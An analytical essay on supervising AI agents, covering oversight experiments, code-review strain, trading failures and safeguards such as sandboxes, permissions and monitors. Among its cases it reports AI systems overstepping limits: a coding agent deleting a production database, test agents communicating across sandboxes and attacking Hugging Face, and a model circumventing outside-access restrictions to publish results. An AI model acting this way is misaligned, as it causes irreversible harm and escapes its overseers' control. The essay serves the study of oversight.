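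Real supervisors might do better or worse than the 39%. The tasks were short and had no consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and participants saw their results after the first three. Their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%, and one said the results had made them suspect a trap. An employee whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to be suspicious. Success also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

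People did better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied website designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. In 10 of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising than when doing the task themselves. They avoided it less often in two and equally often in four. (The paper's text gives the number of improved tasks as 14, but its table shows 10.) With the pre-ticked box, 33% avoided the dark pattern when doing the task themselves and 80% when supervising.

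Participants often managed this by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. A supervisor can prevent some harm this way without understanding exactly what is wrong. However, the experiment compared supervising with doing the task oneself, so some of the improvement may have come from Operator, which was good at avoiding these traps. Participants also tended to look only at the option the agent had chosen, and one admitted to not having seen the other products.

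### Code review when the code doubles

The experiments lasted about an hour. The best evidence on the effect of a growing workload over months comes from code review. Software developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month by April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably caused only part of this increase. Comparing developers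 who used AI with colleagues in the same months, the paper estimates a gain of about 1.46 times.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, because it also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
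| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. The amount of code with no human review grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests the company produced earlier, it later produced 310 in the same time. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310.

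Despite this, the usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious faults and nothing had replaced it, reverts and fixes would probably have risen.

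The merge rate is the weakest of these signs, because it partly measures how strict the reviewers are. If they became more lenient, the rate could stay high while the code got worse. The revert rate only reflects faults that someone notices, and faults are less likely to be noticed when fewer people read the code. Reverts can also fall as a share of pull requests while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. None of these measures captures undetected faults, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that the figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some harm. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, human review may not have been catching much before, or the problems may take longer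 to appear.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which such a fault stayed hidden. A coding agent from the company Lovable reversed the logic of a login check, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. The build and publishing process didn't catch the mistake, and more than 170 applications were published with it. One of them exposed the records of 18,697 users.

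This was a single, unusual company with no limit on spending for AI tools. Data from public projects also suggest, though less clearly, that people review less as agents write more. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but somebody may have read the code without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' open-source projects, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For people running whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. People had reviewed only about half of the fleet operators' code even before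 agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

### Staying alert and taking over

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that agents could become harder to supervise as they improve. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Dissanayake and colleagues summarise later research that found people monitor a reliable system less closely. Their own experiment found tentative evidence of the same effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but one of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the visible failure. However, the second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

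People who monitor a system can also lose what psychologists call situation awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a control system for drone fleets, divides this into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In the customer-records example, a progress bar lets the user see that the agent has finished 25 batches, but it doesn't help them understand that some of the merges have combined relatives' records, or anticipate that the company's billing program will send invoices from the merged table that evening.

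The more a system does by itself, the less its operators may understand its current state, and the less able they are to step in, as Endsley and Kiris described in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). A person whose approval the system needs is formally a "human in the loop", but can still be out of the loop in Endsley and Kiris's sense if they have stopped following the work.

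Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people's judgement declines when they supervise AI agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as software sends them more actions to check. In the model, additional reviews help up to a point and then do harm. This result comes from a simulation, and the paper names a study of real reviewers as the obvious next step.

Drivers of automated cars seem to offer a more hopeful comparison. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which people had to take back control of a car, and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. If drivers can take back control that quickly, we might expect a person supervising an agent to do so within a minute.

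But the driver has an easier job. They mainly need to know where the car is now and what is around it, and they can see most of this through the windscreen. They rarely need to know what the car was doing half an hour ago. They also usually know from long practice what a safe position looks like. The 2.7 seconds measures how soon people took over, not how well they understood the situation or how well they then drove.

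The state of an agent's work depends on what it did earlier. To take over the customer table at row 25,000, the user has to know which rule the agent applied, which of about 5,000 merges were wrong and whether the original rows still exist. The screen may show none of this. The user also can't rely on a practised response, because each task is different.

A user can press a stop button in two or three seconds, without understanding the fault. Deciding how to continue may take longer than the run itself. This is a reason to stop early and investigate afterwards, provided that stopping causes little disruption and leaves the work in a safe state.

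### Showing people only what matters

Adomaitis argues, however, that supervisors don't need to follow everything. He compares them to an experienced manager of a complex project, who can't know every detail but senses when something is off. In his view, control means having "signals good enough to act on". He wants interfaces that resemble strategy games, in which a player commands many units by moving between an overview and the few places that need attention. He also mentions an experiment in which a group of agents got stuck in loops because they had to validate every intermediate result before going on. They made progress only once they could leave flaws to fix later.

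*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes matching the amount of oversight to an action's possible impact. Reserving approval prompts for irreversible steps follows the same idea. Some developers already use AI to direct their attention during code review. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of respondents had used it to decide which changes to concentrate on, and 13% had used it to choose between pull requests.

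Filtering out most of the harmless approval prompts could save much of the effort that people now waste and leave them more time for the remaining prompts. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval prompts, and experienced users tend to stop approving each action and interrupt more often instead. But a filter only helps if it selects the right decisions for people to review and they judge those decisions well.

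Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the second condition under favourable circumstances. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants worked with one of three arrangements:

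| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Average time, including any setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model presented all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with only three necessary ones, but participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. They had fewer prompts to answer than people who were asked to approve every action, but they didn't block more overreaching actions. Having participants write their own rules didn't help either, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up.

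Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, but a user might be glad that the assistant had phoned the airport to confirm a flight. Of the participants using the model's selection, 84% approved that call, and the approval rate falls to about 40% if it is excluded. Participants also knew that no real money or messages were at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a prompt doesn't determine what people will do than that they would be this permissive with their own bank accounts.

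The first condition, that the filter selects the right decisions, is harder to meet outside a simulation. The system must recognise an important decision even when the agent doing the work did not. If the same model does both jobs, it may miss the same thing in both, and it will then fail to flag the mother and her son for the same reason that it never asked about them. A project manager gets warnings from colleagues who have noticed that something is wrong, but a supervisor who relies on this agent's own warnings won't hear about the problems it misses.

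A fixed rule, such as asking before every deletion, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a file and then publishes the file. Each step might pass on its own, so the rule would have to track the whole sequence.

Stopping a dangerous action requires the filter to flag it and the person to refuse it. If the filter flags 90% of dangerous actions and the person refuses 90% of those, together they stop 81%. Improving the display can help only with the actions the filter flags.

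A company can estimate what its filter misses by having someone check a random sample of the merges it let through. Suppose the filter flags the 250 merges between people with different first names and passes the other 9,750. At 14 seconds each, the user could check 200 of the passed merges in about 47 minutes. If all 200 are correct, the true error rate among the passed merges is probably below 1.5%, which still allows for as many as 146 wrong merges. The check takes almost as long as the merge, but it can be done after the agent has finished if the company keeps the original rows. It could also reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for, such as merging a father and son who share a first name and phone number, which this filter would never flag.

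## When systems act before people can react, and what is used instead

The user in the customer-records example can check a sample of merges after the run only because the company kept the original rows. In general, a person can prevent permanent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to halt < intervention window

The intervention window runs from the first sign of trouble, even if nobody is watching, until nobody can undo the harm. One task can have several windows. Suppose the agent starts at 2 pm and merges the mother's and son's records in its first batch. If the company's billing program sends invoices at 6 pm, the user has almost four hours to prevent a wrong invoice. If the agent also emails customers as soon as it merges their records, the user has almost no time to prevent a wrong email.

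Designers can help people intervene in time in three ways. They can improve alarms and displays to help people react faster, make the system act more slowly, or make the harm reversible. The last two give people more time to intervene.

Stopping an agent after it has harmed one customer can still protect others. If the agent makes mistakes at a steady rate, the number it makes before being stopped is that rate multiplied by the time it keeps running. Halving either the agent's speed or the user's reaction time therefore halves the number of mistakes.

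### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has some well-documented examples, because traders handed decisions to fast programs long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made millions of unwanted trades that cost the company over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission published its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

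The program was an order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had been installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new kind of order switched it back on. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and hadn't retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

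Knight's staff had an early warning in 97 emails that an internal system sent them between 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails named the router and the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had also given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running the old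 function too.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. If these had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop could have acted before a person had time to react. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

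Knight's failure lasted 45 minutes, which was long enough for people to intervene, although it is sometimes used as an example of machines acting too fast for people to react. Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. That is still a large loss, so better-prepared staff would have reduced the need for an automatic stop but not removed it.

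The router was also a fixed program that repeated one mistake. An AI agent may try something different when it meets an obstacle, which can make a fault harder to diagnose. The case is therefore better evidence about how organisations prepare for failures than about how AI agents fail. The SEC found that Knight had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, for example, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. It fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly whether it could block erroneous orders.

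The US rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders beyond preset limits, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system. The SEC faulted Knight for relying on a tool that depended on a person to act. Knight paid $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the US rule.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

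On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. An automatic pause in trading came just before the recovery. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reported their investigation of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Much of the early selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's selling program sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to the findings, as quoted by the journalist Kevin Drum (2010), selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared during the pause. Prices stabilised when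 trading resumed.

The five-second pause took effect without anyone having to notice the problem or decide to act. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, since an average adult could read only about 20 words in that time. The findings, as reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), suggest that a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset their parameters, though a pause this short probably helped the algorithms more.

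The timing suggests the pause helped, but nobody can know how prices would have moved without it. The pause also didn't stop the selling program, which continued until 2:51 while prices rose. It applied only to the E-Mini, and a second shortage of buyers began at about the same time. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual securities as well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after a major news event.

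A pause would help a single AI agent less than it helps a market. During a market pause, other traders can change their minds and make new offers. If the harness paused the record-merging agent for five seconds, the agent would resume with the same rule about phone numbers. The company would benefit only if a person or another program used the pause to check the work, correct the rule or end the run.

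### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the production database his company's customers were using. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. According to Crane, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and all the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single request to the company's hosting provider, Railway.

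Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but warns that parts of the account rely on the chatbot's own explanation of what it did.

Someone watching the screen closely might have had no chance to intervene, even though a person can press a stop button in two or three seconds and there were nine. The first visible sign may have been the request itself, and stopping the agent then wouldn't have recalled it.

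PocketOS could have prevented the deletion without anyone reacting quickly. The Verge reports that the agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, and that the company hadn't realised how much access the token gave. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that PocketOS was using the agent on live systems instead of confining it to a test environment. The request would have failed with a token that couldn't delete anything, and a backup that the token couldn't reach would have made recovery easier.

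### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The longest delay in these cases came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the models' skill at cybersecurity, with fewer safeguards than in its products. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation give the main dates:

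- Late May: A team at OpenAI sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission.
- 8 July: Agents in a new round of tests start exchanging messages.
- 11–13 July: Agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing which AI model was behind it.
- 19 July: A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents. It announces this the next day.

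According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The outside investigators were two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. A person spending 10 seconds on each message or file would need almost five working weeks to read them all. The investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, although they describe these agents as often unreliable.

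Hugging Face also relied on AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend. To understand the attack, the company's own AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack data, so it switched to a model it could run itself. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

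Most of OpenAI's delay came before it noticed the problem. The alert came eight days after the attack began, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a day later, when it was already over. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. As at Knight, there had been earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the people who handled an earlier security incident on 5 July didn't know about the agents' communication or understand its significance.

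OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and had used what it learned to improve the monitoring for its investigation. So monitors may do worse on an incident that nobody has studied.

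These tests were also unusual because the agents' task was to exploit weaknesses in software, and some had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions used for ChatGPT. The incident is evidence that agents can do harm for days before their developer notices, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its record-merging agent is to do anything similar.

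OpenAI concluded that it needs safeguards that work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves". For its most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives them the clear instruction that Knight's staff lacked. But 30 minutes is two-thirds of the time Knight's router took to do its damage, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

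### Safeguards that don't need a quick reaction

A company can reduce its dependence on fast reactions in several ways. Each has a cost, and each would let some harm through in the customer-records example:

| Safeguard | In the customer-records example | Main cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can mark rows as merged, but can't delete them, send emails or contact outside services | Someone has to work out in advance what the task needs, and the agent gets stuck if they allow too little | The agent merges the wrong people, because it has permission to merge |
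| Delayed or staged execution | The agent merges 1,000 rows and waits for a check before it continues | The job takes longer, and customers may change their details in the meantime | The first 1,000 rows happen to contain no families |
| Backups and undo | The company keeps a copy of the rows where the agent can't change it, and a record of every merge | The company has to store and protect another copy of personal data, and test that it can restore it | An invoice goes to the wrong person before anyone restores the rows |
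| Spending and rate limits | The agent can make at most 20 merges a minute | The job takes more than eight hours instead of one | The agent makes the same mistakes slowly, and nobody notices |
| Automatic stop | The harness halts the agent if too many merges join people with different first names | False alarms interrupt good work | The agent merges a father and son who share a first name |
| Monitoring that escalates to a person | A second model checks the agent's actions, and pauses the agent and alerts the user if something looks wrong | Checking costs computing time, and false alarms take up the user's attention | Both models take a shared phone number as proof of a duplicate |

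Of these safeguards, only permissions can make a harm impossible from the start. If the agent can't delete rows, nobody has to notice a deletion in time. But it is hard to know what a permission actually covers, as PocketOS discovered.

Staged execution works better for common mistakes than for rare ones. Suppose a job involves 10,000 merges, of which 100 combine relatives by mistake. A first batch of 200 merges would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one of these mistakes. If the job had only 10 such mistakes, the chance would fall to about 18%. The user would also have to recognise the mistake.

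The rate limit trades time for safety. Without it, the agent makes 10,000 merges in an hour, so a user who discovers the problem after 30 minutes has 5,000 merges to review. At 20 merges a minute, the user would have only 600. But if the user discovers the problem only after the run has ended, the limit has added more than seven hours to the run without preventing any wrong merges. A limit on spending or on the number of merges also applies equally to correct and wrong merges. In Knight's stock trading, the danger was the size of the position, so a limit on it would have helped directly.

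If the company restores the whole table from a backup the next morning, it loses the correct merges and any addresses that customers updated overnight. With a record of each merge, the user can separate the mother and her son without changing any other customer's records, but someone still has to know which pair to separate.

Someone has to choose what an automatic stop measures and how much of it is too much. In this example, about five merges in each batch join records with different first names. Some of these merges combine members of a family, and others combine two records for one person who registered under a nickname and a full name. If the harness stops the agent at the first such merge, it will interrupt every batch. If it waits for 20, it may never stop the agent. The stop also has to come between merges, so that it doesn't leave one half-finished.

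Monitoring by a second model can change the timing condition itself. If the monitor alerts the user but lets the agent continue, the user still has to notice, understand, decide and halt the agent within the window. If the monitor pauses the agent before alerting the user, only two steps have to be fast:

time for the monitor to notice + time for the harness to halt < intervention window

The user can then take an hour to understand what happened while the agent sits idle. Anthropic's auto mode similarly blocks a suspicious action first and brings in the user only after repeated blocks. But if an action does its damage at once, the check has to come before it. A monitor that read each request after the agent had sent it would have been too late to help PocketOS.

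Safeguards can also fail together. PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted the database deleted them too. A second safeguard helps more if it depends on something different from the first, such as a different access key or a rule written by someone who knows the customers.

### Do separate sandboxes make close monitoring unnecessary?

The journalist Timothy Lee argued in the summer of 2025, about a year before the Hugging Face attack, that limits set in advance could replace most step-by-step supervision. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he describes trying to supervise Claude Code through its approval prompts. He often didn't understand the actions he was asked to approve or the reasons for them, and he soon gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands.

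To keep people in control, Lee recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent access only to what its task requires. This is hard to apply strictly to employees, because they do many jobs in a week and need broad access. But a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and run it in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that usually doesn't need to contain real user data. The user doesn't have to watch the agent closely. They can look at the result and, if it's bad, delete that copy and try again.

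For high-stakes decisions, Lee wants to keep a process that many organisations already use, in which someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Software companies also test new code, release it to a small share of users first and reverse it if something goes wrong. In the customer-records example, the agent would work on a copy of the table and propose a list of merges. The user would review the list, and the company would apply it to a few customers before the rest.

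Lee was responding to researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had warned that competition might force organisations to cut back on human checks. He replies that review often takes little time compared with the work that follows it. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and building it takes a year, a week's review hardly delays the opening. Seeing the design may also remind the chief executive of a requirement she forgot to mention. This is a good argument for factories but weaker for jobs such as blocking a fraudulent payment, where a late decision is of little use.

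A reader raised a similar objection about bodyguards and soldiers, who may not have time to wait for approval. In the comments, Lee accepted that machines will increasingly make fast tactical decisions, as self-driving cars already do, but expected people to keep making the strategic ones. Another reader objected that a sandbox works only if the AI system can't hack its way out.

The Hugging Face attack supports that second objection. The agents were "in separate sandboxes" (Greenblatt, 2026), but they still communicated with each other and reached other companies' systems. The harm happened while the agents were working, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the sandboxes and check only the results. On this evidence, a company that tests highly capable agents on hacking tasks has to monitor the sandbox as well as build it.

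Communication also weakens one of the main advantages of using separate copies, which is that a failure in one should not spread to the others. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping its sandbox. At least one would succeed about 70% of the time. If the agents can't communicate, usually only one or two get out. If the first one can tell the others how it escaped, all 1,200 might get out.

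Lee could reply that a bad sandbox is a reason to build a better one. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, and most of Lee's other recommendations don't depend on a perfect one. A staged release, for example, would still limit the damage from faulty code. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Lee's advice still looks sensible for the record-merging agent, which has no hacking task and no obvious reason to leave its sandbox. Keeping real customer data out of the sandbox would protect customers even if nobody watched the agent, although the user would eventually have to apply the merges to the real table.

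### Pausing a long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI has described one attempt to combine advance limits, monitoring and human decisions. Its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The post describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. When OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed.

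In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. It spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. Nobody could undo the publication, so the chance to intervene was during the hour before it, when a monitor could have noticed that the model was trying to get around a restriction.

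OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like this. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and gave users a clearer view of its actions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions as well as each step. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

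To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on the machine, but it timed out before running. Someone with work running on that machine might have rated the action more severe. OpenAI doesn't report how many actions the safeguards caught or how often they stopped harmless work.

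OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but the trial was short and covered only limited internal use. The Hugging Face attack happened the same summer, in tests where OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning. A company that wants to replace constant human attention with monitoring also needs to know which of its agents it monitors.

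The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often, and says this has not made it weaker. This matters because frequent false alarms can also cause approval fatigue. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day and the monitor wrongly pauses 2% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to deal with about 20 false alarms a day, which would take five hours at 15 minutes each, and a real problem might have to wait while they did so.

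### What is left for people to do

With these safeguards in place, people set limits before the work starts, handle the cases the system escalates, and decide whether an agent or model should continue.

Setting limits takes foresight. In the customer-records example, the user has to decide whether the agent may delete rows and who will review doubtful merges before seeing any of those merges. The user has time to think but might still overlook households, and may need to revise the limits when the first batch reveals something unexpected.

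Like Bainbridge's plant operators, who had to take over a process they hadn't been controlling, a person who receives an alert about an agent needs time to understand the situation. Taking that time is safe only if the system has already paused. The company also has to make sure someone is available. Hugging Face's attackers were active over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

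The decision whether to continue can be as small as whether to restart one merge with a better rule, or as large as whether to withdraw a model from everyone who uses it. Withdrawing a model can take weeks to decide, as it did at OpenAI, and a monitor's alarm isn't enough to decide it. Somebody with the authority to stop the work has to weigh its value against the chance of another failure.

This can keep a human in the loop for some decisions but not others. If a monitor pauses the agent and the harness waits for the user's answer, the user is in the loop for the decision to restart, but not for the merges between alerts. A company could truthfully claim that a person approves every restart, even if no one looked at the 10,000 merges.

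Supporters of continuous collaboration would probably accept automatic stops as protection, but not as a replacement for collaboration. A user who hears from the agent only when an alarm goes off has little chance to mention that families share phone numbers. Thinking Machines Lab argues that people can't fully specify what they know in advance, which applies to limits as much as to instructions. On this view, the user should still be able to talk to the agent between alarms.

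Supporters of autonomy consider this arrangement close to ideal, because the agent does the work and the person makes a few important decisions. Lee expects people to keep control in this sense, through the goals they set and the proposals they accept. Anthropic's proposal for regulation, that people should be able to monitor and intervene effectively, would also allow this arrangement, provided the alerts reach someone who can act on them.

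Critics of human oversight would care less about the label than about what happens if the person fails. The customers are safe if the agent stays paused when the user sleeps through an alert. But if the agent carries on after 30 minutes without an answer, the company is still relying on the user as the safeguard, and the user is likely to be blamed.
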